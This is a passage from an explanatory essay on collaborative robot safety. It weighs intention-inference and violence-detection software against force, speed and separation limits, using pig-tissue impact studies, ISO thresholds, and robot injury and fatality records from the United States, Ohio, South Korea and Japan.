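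| Viewers in the laboratory, Rutkowska and colleagues | 64 videos of people at a table | 50.8% (median) |
| Viewers online, Rutkowska and colleagues | The same 64 videos | 46.9% |

The online viewers did slightly worse than guessing, by a margin that luck alone would rarely produce, so some may have relied on a misleading cue. Rutkowska and colleagues didn't measure the actors' movements, so they can't tell whether the videos contained too little information or people failed to use it. Either way, people don't seem to read these intentions well from a single ordinary grasp.

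The classifier's success is more encouraging for robots, which can use precise measurements. But it distinguished only two intentions, with the same bottle in the same place, using data from markers on the hand. If Cavallo and colleagues tested it by leaving out one movement at a time, it had also been trained on other movements by the same person. A robot in a kitchen would have to distinguish many more intentions, in people it had never observed.

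These experiments also don't show that movement would reveal Mr Hyde's intention. Someone about to pour from a bottle needs to hold it at an angle that makes pouring easy, which would explain why their grasp differs from that of someone about to drink. Pouring and drinking require different next movements, as do fitting and throwing a disk. Jekyll and Hyde make the same cut, so neither needs to prepare for it differently. The experiment on cooperation and competition comes closer because it varied a social purpose, but people probably also reach differently when they are racing an opponent.

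Hyde might still hesitate less, or press harder, than a surgeon would. Most attackers with knives don't move like surgeons, and video could often be used to tell them apart. This is evidence against the claim that movement contains no information about intention. It does not establish that two people with different purposes must move differently, and a person who wants to hide a purpose has a reason to copy the innocent movement.

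### Recognising violence from skeletons

Software that looks for violence in surveillance video is a more practical test of how much can be inferred from movement. Many systems reduce each person to a skeleton of joints, such as the shoulders, elbows and knees, and analyse only how those joints move from frame to frame. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026) describes such a system and argues that the method is well suited to public spaces because strong body movements and close interactions are key signs of physical violence.

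*Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection* (2026) applies the idea to violent pushing. The software uses joint angles, torso lean and similar features to detect when one person is pushing another. It was accurate in good light when the people were large enough in the picture, but less so in poor light or at extreme distances from the camera. The researchers call posture a robust indicator of "aggressive intent". That goes too far, because a person who pushes a friend out of the way of a bicycle presumably also leans forward and extends both arms.

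Telling violent contact from harmless contact is harder than detecting contact. A hug and a chokehold both bring two bodies close together, and children wrestling for fun make many of the same movements as children fighting. A judo throw looks violent because the same movement would be violent without the mat, the uniform and the consent. Skeleton data leaves out the mat and the uniform, and even full video may not show whether both people agreed to the contact.

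*What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026) tested how much detailed body movement helps with this distinction. The researchers compared five ways of describing two people in a video, keeping the rest of the system the same. The simplest used only the rectangles that tracking software draws around people, which give their rough size and position. The most detailed was learned directly from the positions of their joints. None of the versions that used joints did better than the rectangles. The comparison included only 15 violent or otherwise abnormal videos, so joints could still have a small advantage that the test could not detect.

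In a second, more surprising result, the software kept between 39% and 91% of its advantage over guessing when the researchers gave it only the part of each abnormal video from before the incident began. For example, a detector that scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing would still score between about 0.62 and 0.77 without seeing any of the violence.

Software could score well on such a test for at least two reasons. People may argue or square up to each other before a fight, in which case the software has found a useful warning sign. Or the violent videos may come from different places or cameras than the peaceful ones, in which case the software has learned differences that won't help it elsewhere. Until researchers can separate these explanations, a good score is weak evidence that the software recognises violence, let alone intention.

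A detector with limited accuracy could still work as a screening test. Suppose a camera records 10,000 close contacts in a week and ten of them are assaults. If the software flags 90% of the assaults and 5% of everything else, it will flag nine assaults and about 500 harmless contacts. A guard who can check a flag in a few seconds might find that useful, but a robot that physically intervened at every flag would mostly interrupt harmless contacts, such as hugs.

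### A worker's next movement and a user's request

Engineers might have two different reasons for wanting a robot to infer intention. A factory robot could predict where a worker's hand will go next, so it can keep out of the way. A household robot could work out what a user wants it to do, and whether it ought to help. Success at predicting hand movements is weak evidence that a robot can understand requests.

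Predicting a worker's next movement requires inferring only what Jacob calls a motor intention, the kind that the grasping experiments found in people's movements. In the earlier example of speed and separation monitoring, most of the distance was there in case the person kept walking towards the robot. If the robot could predict that she was about to turn away, it could work much closer to her.

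A wrong prediction removes this protection just when a worker needs it. If she reaches for things 100 times an hour, and a robot predicts each movement as accurately as Cavallo and colleagues' classifier, the robot will be wrong about eight times an hour. Not every mistake would lead to a collision, but machinery standards require safety functions to be far more reliable than that.

The warning may also come too late. The cue that most influenced Cavallo and colleagues' viewers was the height of the wrist when the reach was 70% complete. A typical reach took about a second, which leaves about 0.3 seconds before the fingers touch the bottle and the next movement can begin. That is less than the 0.4 seconds the robot in the separation example needed to stop.

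It is therefore more sensible to use predictions for efficiency and a motion limit for protection. A robot can plan a path that avoids where it expects the worker's hand to be, while software such as SARA shield checks each step assuming the hand could move in any direction. If the prediction is wrong, the robot has to slow down or stop, but the worker is no less safe.

When a user asks a robot to do something, there is often no human movement to interpret, and the robot's own movement hasn't happened yet. The robot has to rely on the user's words, the surroundings and whatever it knows about the person. In an example from *Investigating the ability to read others' intentions using humanoid robots*, someone reaches for a drawer while an unopened bottle of wine is on the table. An observer will guess from the bottle that the person wants a bottle opener and not a fork. A robot could make the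 same guess if the user asked it to fetch "the thing from the drawer".

Guesses like this work because most people want ordinary things. They are much less reliable against someone trying to deceive the robot. A user who wants to trick somebody into drinking soap can claim that the mug needs washing, and the request, the soap and the mug will all look normal. The robot might notice if the user then offered the mug to a guest, but by then it would already have poured the soap.

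When a request is honest but ambiguous, the robot can ask for clarification. Asking is also a better way to establish consent than inferring it. If a man asks a robot to lift his mother out of her chair, she has to agree, however good his motives are. The draft Chinese rule on intimate contact also relies on asking, but it refers to confirmation from the user, who may not be the person the robot is about to touch.

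Asking has limits too. A person with dementia may not understand the question, and someone who has collapsed can't answer it. Under Brown's opinion, a doctor can consider consent implied if an unconscious person needs prompt treatment to save life or limb. To apply a similar rule, a robot would have to recognise a medical emergency, which again depends on much more than how anyone is moving.

### Injury without intention

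Simons and Cardi compare a practical joker with a dangerous driver. The joker sprays a stranger with a water gun and is liable for battery because the joker intended the contact, even though the stranger may only get wet. The driver goes 50 miles per hour over the speed limit, loses control of the car and kills someone, but is liable only for negligence because the driver didn't intend the contact.

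If harm means injury, intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The boy in the classroom was hurt although nobody meant to hurt him, and an attacker who swings and misses hurts nobody. When a robot arm crushes a worker's hand, the cause is usually a fault, a mistake or bad luck. In those cases, a system that searched for hostile intentions would find none, however well it worked.

Motion limits have the opposite advantage, because they apply regardless of intent. If an arm is physically unable to push with more than 50 newtons, that limit holds even when its operator is furious with a colleague. The arm doesn't have to recognise the anger, and the operator can't get a stronger push by lying about why they want it.

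A limit on force or speed may protect people less well from deliberate harm than from accidents, though. Integrators test the contacts that seem likely, but someone who wants to cause harm will look for cases nobody tested. They might attach a blade, or program the arm to hold a door shut during a fire, which takes very little force and no movement.

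## Whether the same motion causes the same injury

Someone who believes that motion determines harm might treat blades as an exception and argue that speed, mass and force determine the injury from more ordinary objects. Much of the evidence on this comes from three studies led by Robin Jeanne Kirschner at the Technical University of Munich, in which researchers hit pigs' feet with metal shaped like the edges of tools and workpieces. The limits in current standards are based on blunt contact, so they are of little use to a factory whose robots handle screwdrivers and circuit boards.

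### Sharp metal at an angle

The most recent study, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026), reports 1,080 collisions between two pendulums. One represented the robot, with an effective mass of between 1.4 and 9.5 kilograms, and struck the other at 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second. The other carried part of a pig's front foot, with the claws standing in for fingers and the middle of the foot for the back of the hand. Its effective mass was about 2.6 kilograms to imitate a hand and forearm, or 6.4 kilograms to imitate a whole arm. Both pendulums could swing away afterwards, so these were free contacts.

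The robot pendulum hit the foot with one of three aluminium shapes: a wedge with a 90-degree ridge, a sheet 1.6 millimetres thick, or the pointed corner of a tetrahedron, which Kirschner and colleagues call an edge. It struck at 45 or 70 degrees to the skin (90 degrees would be head-on), then slid along the surface. The researchers repeated each combination of shape, angle, speed and masses six times.

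After each collision, the researchers inspected the skin, and dissected the foot if they suspected deeper damage. They sorted the results into five severity classes based on the machinery standard. S0 means no visible injury and includes imprints that fade. S1 is a minor injury that needs first aid, such as a cut or graze, and S2 is one that needs professional treatment but heals, such as a damaged tendon or a broken bone. S3 injuries are permanent and S4 injuries are fatal, but the researchers expected neither at these energies.

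| Damage | 540 impacts at 45° | 540 impacts at 70° |
|---|---|---|
| Skin imprint | 154 | 255 |
| Skin cut | 27 | 80 |
| Skin abrasion | 31 | 19 |
| Tendon injury | 1 | 6 |

Leaving out imprints, the injury rate was 11% at 45 degrees and 19% at 70, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. The more direct blows caused three times as many cuts but fewer abrasions, so the angle affected both the kind and the number of injuries. Every mass and speed occurred equally often at both angles, so mass and speed can't explain the difference.

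Kinetic energy mattered, but the ranges for different injuries overlapped heavily. At 70 degrees, the median was 4.71 joules for impacts that caused no visible injury, 7.81 for S1 injuries and 9.93 for S2. Yet a quarter of the impacts without visible injury had more than 8.63 joules, and a quarter of the S1 injuries happened below 3.89. At 45 degrees, one blow from the edge damaged a tendon at only 2.87 joules, although half of the impacts without visible injury at that angle had more than 4.54.

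Some of this overlap arises because the figures combine all three shapes, and some because they count the pendulum's entire kinetic energy, when only part of it goes into the tissue. Zanella and colleagues point out that limiting a robot's total energy amounts to assuming that the body part is infinitely heavy, which overestimates the risk in free contact.

For example, at 70 degrees and with the heavier arm, the sheet cut skin at 2 metres per second even on the lightest pendulum, which carried about 3.0 joules. The heaviest pendulum carried about 4.7 joules at 1 metre per second, yet Kirschner and colleagues mention no cuts at that speed. This may be because the light, fast pendulum transferred more energy to the tissue, about 2.5 joules compared with 1.9 for the heavy, slow one under the two-mass collision model. Modelling the collision therefore helps explain why the injuries differ, but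 it does not account for the effects of shape and angle.

### Free and clamped impacts at the same energy

Two earlier studies used the same three shapes for head-on blows. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights of about 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto pig claws that couldn't move away. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, carried out 720 free impacts with pendulums.

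The clamped study is the better test of whether force determines injury, because the 2026 study's force readings showed no clear pattern. On average, the edge cut the skin at 496 newtons, the sheet at 860 and the wedge at 1,279. Individual results varied by hundreds of newtons, so the averages are rough. Still, a force that usually cuts the skin with one shape evidently may not do so with another.

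In the free head-on impacts, shape affected injury even at moderate speeds. With the lighter arm at speeds up to 1 metre per second, the edge cut the skin in 25% of cases, the sheet in 6% and the wedge in none. The claws were also more easily injured than the back of the foot, where the wedge and the sheet spread their energy over a larger area. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that, if imprints are acceptable, a robot that could distinguish the back of a hand from a finger before impact could move up to eight times as fast towards the back of the hand as towards the finger.

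Head-on blows also caused more cuts than angled ones, with 333 in 720 impacts compared with 107 in 1,080, even though the head-on study included slower collisions. The lightest robot pendulum was heavier in the head-on study, which may explain some of the difference.

Thumm and colleagues used the two earlier studies to set SARA shield's energy limits for a hand. The table compares these limits with the 2026 study's thresholds for angled blows. The corresponding speeds for a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms are in brackets.

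| Shape | Clamped, head-on | Free, head-on | Free, at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.12 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.50 m/s) | 0.78 J (0.72 m/s) |
| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.27 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.77 m/s) | 1.10 J (0.86 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.18 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.15 m/s) | 2.68 J (1.34 m/s) |

At this mass, a robot moving at 0.45 metres per second arrives with 0.3 joules. If the hand is free, that energy is below the limit for all three shapes. If the hand is clamped, the same energy is nearly three times the limit for the sheet, six times the limit for the wedge and 15 times the limit for the edge. A blunt surface would still be acceptable, because ISO's limit for a blunt blow to the hand is 0.49 joules.

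The effect of clamping depends on the object's shape, so the two can't be corrected for separately. Clamping the hand reduces the permitted energy by a factor of about 8 for the sheet, 19 for the edge and 40 for the wedge. The wedge is less dangerous than the sheet to a free hand but more dangerous to a clamped one. That reversal may be due to chance, since the clamped study included only three impacts under each set of conditions.

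A single low speed limit doesn't make every contact safe, because injury also depends on the robot's shape. Thumm and colleagues note that ISO's reduced-speed mode treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe but permits only blunt shapes. A 3-kilogram robot at that speed has 0.094 joules of kinetic energy, almost five times the limit for clamped contact with an edge. In the clamped tests, contact at 0.25 metres per second or faster easily cut the skin.

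The thresholds for angled blows are approximate. Edges cut the skin in a few tests even at the lowest energy tested, about 0.7 joules, so Kirschner and colleagues think the edge threshold needs checking at lower energies. They also based their thresholds on the fifth percentile of the energies at which injuries occurred, which is different from a 5% chance of injury, and they warn that injuries below the threshold remain possible.

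### What animal tissue can show

Pig claws resemble human fingers in structure, and their bones seem to be about as strong. The sheet broke the pig bones at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons. Kirschner and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Hohendorff and colleagues, in which most fingers from human corpses broke at between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons when clamped in a car window.

Pig skin is a poorer substitute. Slaughterhouses toughen it with heat, and it is 1 to 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 on the back of a human hand. Kirschner and colleagues therefore repeated some of the clamped tests on chicken drumsticks, which have thinner skin. The wedge cut pig skin at an average of 1,279 newtons and chicken skin at 93. Human skin may well fall in between, but a nearly fourteenfold range is too wide for choosing a limit. Chicken bones are even less informative because they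 are hollow.

Dead tissue doesn't bruise or swell either. Kirschner and colleagues counted skin imprints as harmless, but some of the 409 imprints in the 2026 study might have become bruises on a living hand.

These problems matter much more for the absolute thresholds than for the comparisons. The researchers used the same kind of tissue with each shape and angle, so toughened skin is unlikely to explain why an edge cut it more often than a wedge. The comparisons are therefore enough to reject the claim that speed and mass determine the injury. But the errors would make a safety limit too high. Kirschner and colleagues think that human thresholds will be no higher than those of pigs, which leaves open that they are lower, so a robot could stay below every number in the table and still cut someone.

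SARA shield also applies the results beyond the hand, setting the same limits for clamped contact with sharp shapes on the arm, chest and face. Results from a pig's claw are a poor guide to how a sharp edge would injure an eye.

### Children, older people and fragile bones

The limits for blunt contact are based partly on the Mainz pain study of healthy adults. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the researchers held the relevant body part in place, and subjects pressed a button when the pain started. The method requires subjects who can feel pain normally and report it promptly.

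In healthy adults, a force usually becomes painful before it is strong enough to injure. The gap between the two forces could be much smaller for someone with osteoporosis, whose bones break more easily but who may not feel pain any sooner. A person with nerve damage from diabetes might feel little pain at a force that breaks the skin. In both cases, a pain threshold measured in healthy adults could be too high to use as a safety limit, and the person's own pain threshold might not be a better one.

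The Mainz team found that age made little difference to pain, but older people may still need a separate limit, because the study included nobody over 66 and didn't measure how easily the subjects' bones would break. In Hohendorff and colleagues' experiment, the weakest finger broke at 291 newtons, less than a third of the force that most of the others withstood. That is about twice ISO's limit for sustained pressing on the back of the hand, but barely above the 280 newtons it allows in the first half-second of contact. The comparison is rough, because a car window loads a finger differently than a robot does, but it suggests that the safety margin for the most fragile people may be thin.

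Children are an even harder case because the contact model can give misleading results for them. In the earlier example, a robot with an effective mass of 12 kilograms was allowed to hit an adult's free hand at up to 1.35 metres per second. If an engineer halved the hand's effective mass to represent a child and changed nothing else, the permitted speed would rise to 1.89 metres per second, because a lighter hand recoils more easily. The engineer would also need a force limit and a stiffness for children's tissue, which the Mainz study can't provide.

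The injury also depends on the person's height. A robot arm that would hit an adult's chest might hit a child's face, and ISO's energy limit for a blunt blow is 1.6 joules for the chest but only 0.11 for the face. An arm set to the chest limit would therefore hit the child's face with almost 15 times the energy allowed.

### The British review of the draft limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned an early review of the draft that became ISO's 2016 specification. *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots* (2012), also known as RR906, covered the evidence for these force limits, ways of testing them, equipment failures and human behaviour. HSE states that the report's conclusions do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

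*Be on guard for cobot safety* (Robinson, 2023) summarises the main criticisms of the specification. Critics said it gave too little weight to psychology, behaviour, workplace organisation and how fast people move. They also said its criteria for an acceptable collision left out how often injuries happen.

The evidence has improved since 2012, mainly because the Mainz study measured thresholds for slow pressing. The 2016 limits for impacts still had a weaker basis. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety in worker-robot collaborative operations* notes that they came from literature surveys, and the 2025 standard keeps the same values. That standard also requires force and pressure measurements, which address part of the concern about testing.

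The criticisms about movement and frequency are still partly valid. Suppose the hand in the example above is moving towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the speed that ISO assumes for arms and hands when it calculates safe distances. They then collide at a relative speed of 3.35 metres per second instead of 1.35, and the model predicts a peak force of about 690 newtons, which is over the 280-newton limit. An engineer who calculates the robot's speed limit as if the hand were still will underestimate the force of such a collision.

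A limit on the force of each contact doesn't account for how often contact happens, and even a small risk of injury adds up over many contacts. In the Mainz study, about one measurement in 750 left a small bruise. At that rate, a worker who had 20 similar contacts a day for 230 days would get about six bruises a year, while a worker who had one contact a year would probably never get any.

HSE announced in June that it would prepare practical guidance with the trade body Automate UK and the Manufacturing Technology Centre on how collaborative robots can work safely alongside people (*Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry guidance*, 2026).

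### Adding shape and clamping to the limit

Defenders of motion limits can reasonably reply to the pig experiments that shape, angle and clamping are physical facts, which an engineer can measure without knowing what the robot's action is for. If a speed limit is unsafe for a pointed tool, the engineer can set a lower one. Kirschner and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold to suit the type of contact. They present their results as a way to make energy limits work, not as a reason to abandon them.

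In the clamped study, Kirschner and colleagues tried this with a robot holding a screwdriver and then a circuit board. They treated the screwdriver's tip as an edge and the board as a sheet, chose a posture that gave the arm a low effective mass, and used their data to set speeds of 0.1 metres per second for the screwdriver and 0.2 for the board. The robot hit pig claws held against a wall. It made good contact with the bone 16 times with the screwdriver and 13 times with the board, and caused no cuts or deeper injuries.

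This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 29 contacts were independent, a true injury rate of nearly 10% would produce no injuries about one time in 20.

Engineers can also deal with some unknowns by assuming the worst, as SARA shield does with clamping. If they don't know the angle of a free contact with a hand, they can assume a head-on blow. This may reduce the robot's performance only modestly. Thumm and colleagues' robot reached 93.7% beside a real person with the tool set to an edge. Most contacts in those tasks would have been free, and the limits for free contact are fairly high even for an edge.

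The same approach doesn't work for an unidentified tool, because there is no sharpest possible object. The edge that Kirschner and colleagues tested was a 90-degree corner of aluminium, while a scalpel, a needle or a piece of broken glass concentrates its energy in a far smaller area. They stress that their thresholds apply only to comparable contact surfaces. The lowest limit in the table, 0.02 joules, therefore covers only the worst shape they tested, and a robot might pick up a worse one.

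A safe limit for contact must therefore include a condition about the tool. For example, ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, considers moving razor-sharp sheets of metal unsuitable for collaborative work, whatever kind of arm the robot uses. In a factory, an integrator can inspect the tool and the workpiece in advance and exclude such objects, but a robot in a kitchen would have to recognise a knife on its own. A camera may not detect sharpness reliably, and a speed sensor can't detect it at all.

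An unknown person poses a similar problem. A camera can estimate someone's height and arm thickness, but it can't measure bone density or loss of sensation. Even for size, SARA shield still relies on someone to report when a particularly large person is nearby. Assuming the most fragile possible person isn't practical either, since people with severe osteoporosis can break a rib by coughing. A more realistic condition would name the group the limit protects, but engineers have measured thresholds mainly for healthy adults.

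If the tool or the person is unknown, the safest option is usually to avoid contact by using speed and separation monitoring. A robot that stacks boxes can do this, but one that washes or lifts a frail person must touch them, and its designer has very little injury data to work from.

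## What robot accident records show

In an injury experiment, the researchers arrange the contact. Accident records add information about how people end up in a robot's way and whether a limit on force, speed or distance could have prevented the injury.

American injury databases have lacked a separate code for robots, so researchers find cases by searching short written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "cobot". The resulting totals are approximate and probably too low.

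### Deaths in the United States

For *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, news stories, government investigations and other documents. Layne read the descriptions that matched the search and confirmed 41 deaths involving robots over the 26 years, or about three every two years.

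In 32 of the 41 cases (78%), the robot touched the person while moving under its own power. Machinery caught or compressed the person in 25 cases (61%), while five people died because something struck them. At least 24 deaths (58.5%) happened during maintenance. Seventeen descriptions include the kind of maintenance, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. One death can count towards several of these figures.

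The maintenance figure is a minimum, because the older descriptions were short and often left out what the person was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths before 2005 and 73% of those from 2005 on. Layne thinks better record-keeping may explain the increase, in which case the later figure is probably closer to the truth for the whole period.

Thirty-four of the deaths involved robots fixed in place. These robots traditionally work inside a cage or cell, which protects people only while they stay outside, and workers may have to go in to clear a jam or clean a sensor. Layne concludes that the best way to prevent such deaths is to keep people out of guarded areas and to use lockout for non-routine work. Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy supply and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on while someone is inside.

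### Severe injuries and everyday claims

American employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when a worker is hospitalized or loses an eye or another body part in an accident. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet.

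Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. This makes sense for people who have good reason to stand close to a machine, because their fingers can be in danger while the rest of their body is well clear.

*Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports much milder injuries. The researchers searched the records of the state's insurance bureau, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, and found 2,399 claims that might involve robots. Three reviewers read each claim and kept 1,076. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. The most common diagnoses were open wounds and bruises, and only one claim was for a death.

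| What happened | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects and equipment | 623 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 222 | 20.6% | 27.1% |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| Exposure to harmful substances or environments | 93 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 24 | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Overexertion includes straining a muscle while lifting robot parts, pushing equipment or loading a machine. The 114 falls cost an average of $21,498, compared with $7,718 for all claims, largely because five falls in the construction industry cost about $1.27 million, more than half the total for all falls. Without those five, contact injuries would have cost about as much as falls and overexertion combined.

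Suresh and colleagues also tried to work out whether the robot had power at the time. It did in 522 claims (48.5%) and did not in 202 (18.8%), and the descriptions of the other 352 were too vague to tell. Of the claims that could be classified, 28% involved a robot without power. The other 72% may include injuries from robots that weren't moving, since someone can fall off a robot that is switched on but standing still.

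Suresh and colleagues classify 75.7% of the claims as "collaborative", a word they use for shared work such as assembly, material handling and welding, whatever the strength of the robot. The figure therefore does not show that force-limited cobots cause most robot injuries. The claims go back to 2001, 15 years before ISO published force limits for robots that touch people, and the largest occupational group was welders and related trades. Of the 486 claims that specified whether the robot was in a cage, 150 involved a caged robot.

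### Accidents in South Korea

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 robot accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, using official statistics and investigation reports. A robot caught or crushed someone in 191 of them (52%) and collided with someone in 134 (36%). Thirteen people fell from a height, and flying objects, such as parts or tools that had come loose, hit 12. Hands and fingers were injured most often (113 cases), and 90 people had injuries to the head or face.

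Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and installation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, though mostly not during routine work. Typically, someone was removing debris without stopping the robot properly, checking the products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Operation and maintenance are hard to separate here, since a worker who reaches in to remove debris is doing much the same thing as several people in Layne's maintenance category.

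Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. In 148 of the unsafe-behaviour accidents, the person had gone somewhere dangerous or touched a dangerous part, and in 13 someone else had operated the robot. The researchers trace much of this behaviour to causes such as stress, haste and fatigue. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because they put 335 of the 369 accidents under "improper physical capability", a category that covers too many of the accidents to explain much. An engineer could describe the same 148 accidents as failures of protection, because the robot kept moving, or was able to start, with a person in reach.

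Their examination of three companies' risk assessments is more useful. One company listed 27 hazards on a line that assembles camera modules, where people work within two metres of a robot with no barrier. Another listed 10 for a machining process, and the third listed 33 for a robot that flips glass panels. None of the assessments considered the worker's state of mind or the stress of the job. This is also a problem for motion limits, because assessors who don't expect a hurried worker to reach behind the arm won't measure the force there.

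Newer Korean totals are similar. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports 355 casualties from 2011 to 2020, including 29 deaths. Comparing these figures with the American ones suggests that trapping is more prominent among more serious injuries.

| Record | Cases | Deaths | Caught or crushed | Struck or collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 1 | 13% | 43% |
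| South Korean casualties, 2011–2020 | 355 | 29 | 53% | 34% |
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 41 | 61% | 12% |

The Ohio figure of 43% combines 301 people struck by an object with 165 who struck against one. The three records define their categories differently, so small differences mean little. But the rise from 13% to 61% is large, and would be expected if clamped contact is more dangerous than free contact.

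### Five investigated accidents

Statistics don't show which precaution would have worked, but individual cases can help. Each accident has at least four possible precautions: a limit on force or speed, a rule that stops the robot when someone comes close, software that interprets the scene, and a lockout.

In 1984, a die-casting operator in Michigan entered a robot's work area without shutting the system down. The hydraulic robot, which moved castings from one machine to another, pinned him between its back end and a steel safety pole. According to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, he had 15 years of experience in die casting and had completed a week of robot training three weeks earlier.

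A lower speed would probably not have saved him, because a machine that keeps pushing can crush a trapped person slowly. Limiting the force to 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms), ISO's current figure for sustained pressing on the chest, might have saved him, but it seems doubtful that a hydraulic robot of the time could have done its job within that limit. A much simpler safeguard would have been a gate that cut the power when he opened it, which would have required detecting only his presence and not what he was doing.

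The second accident happened in December 2015 at a water bottling plant in Washington State and involved a laser-guided driverless forklift. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues report that the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstruction. Investigators think a 45-year-old worker bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull away a piece of plastic. He was outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift automatically resumed work and lowered its forks, crushing him.

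The forklift was stationary when he approached it, so its speed gave no warning. A force limit would also have been difficult to apply, because forks and a carriage weighing 50 kilograms would press down with about 490 newtons even at rest, three and a half times the limit for the chest. Sensors under the forks could have kept them up. Scene-recognition software might have inferred that the plastic had disappeared because a person was removing it. It would be simpler, and enough, to keep the forklift still after a stop until someone standing clear of it presses a button.

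The manufacturer's instructions already required workers to use the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. Claims Journal reports that a sticker on the forklift warned people to stay clear of the forks, and that the plant later bought long-handled cutting tools. Those tools let workers remove plastic without going under the forks, which seems more reliable than expecting workers to remember a procedure.

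The third accident is the best example of a robot misjudging a scene. In November 2023, an employee of a robot company was checking a sensor on a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a vegetable sorting centre in Goseong, South Korea. The gripper seized him and crushed his face and chest, and he died in hospital. According to Asia Business Daily, police believed that the sensor had registered the man as a box, but this was their view the day after the accident, before any investigation was finished.

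If the police were right, a system that could tell a person from a box would have prevented the death, but so would one that stopped when it detected the man, even if it couldn't recognize boxes. Either system would have needed sensors other than the one the man was testing, because he couldn't rely on that one to protect him. Lockout would also have been hard to use, because the test presumably required power. A common alternative is a switch that lets the robot move only while the worker holds it, and then only slowly.

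A force limit could have helped too, but it might have interfered with the robot's work. Suppose a gripper holds a 10-kilogram box by friction on two sides, with a friction coefficient of 0.4. To stop the box slipping, it has to press on each side with

$$F=\frac{mg}{2\mu}=\frac{10\times9.81}{2\times0.4}\approx123\text{ newtons}$$

A gripper of this kind has to press harder whenever the robot accelerates upwards. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons, so the gripper would have very little force to spare. The face tolerates much less.

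In the fourth accident, nobody intended the robot to move. A worker in Washington State was using a controller at his waist to operate a demolition robot, a heavy machine. Schoonover and colleagues report that he tried to move its power cable and bumped the controller against the robot, which then moved and pinned him against a wall with one of its outriggers, the legs that keep it steady. Claims Journal adds that he lost consciousness and missed several months of work. Pressing the emergency stop before touching the cable would have prevented the accident. Limiting the robot's contact force would hardly be practical, because it has to break concrete.

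*死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a list of workplace deaths from the Shizuoka Labour Bureau in Japan, includes the most recent case, which closely resembles the 1984 accident. In June 2025, a temporary worker on a welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a welding jig (a frame that holds parts in place) to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker against the jig, and the worker died the following January.

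Nobody can rerun these accidents, so the answers in the table are judgments.

| Accident | Force or speed limit | Separation rule | Scene understanding | Power lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-casting robot, 1984 | Force limit, but probably impractical | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Probably impractical | Yes, with sensors under the forks | Possibly | Yes |
| Box-lifting robot, 2023 | Force limit, if low enough for the face | Yes, with separate sensors | Yes, if the police were right | Difficult during a test |
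| Demolition robot | Impractical | Yes | Unlikely | Yes, or an emergency stop |
| Transfer robot, 2025 | Force limit, if the robot could still do its job | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

A rule keeping robots a minimum distance from people might have worked in all five cases. That supports motion limits, since such a rule is one. But it would have had to cover places where the designers may not have expected anyone to be, such as under the forks or behind the arm. Five cases are far too few to generalise from, especially as investigators and journalists tend to pick unusual ones.

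### What limits could have prevented

These records offer considerable support for force and speed limits. The deaths that Layne identified mostly seem to involve traditional industrial robots, including six that served die-casting or injection moulding machines, four forklifts, four welding robots and three presses. Machines like these can push far harder than ISO allows for contact with people. An arm that can't exceed 50 newtons would not have crushed anyone's chest, so factories could probably avoid some deaths by using weak robots wherever they can do the job.

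This supports the idea of limits, but it isn't a real test of ISO's limits. That would require counting the contacts within those limits and the injuries they caused, and these records contain neither count. Some of the bruises in Ohio may have come from robots that met the limits, but the claims don't give the force of the contact.

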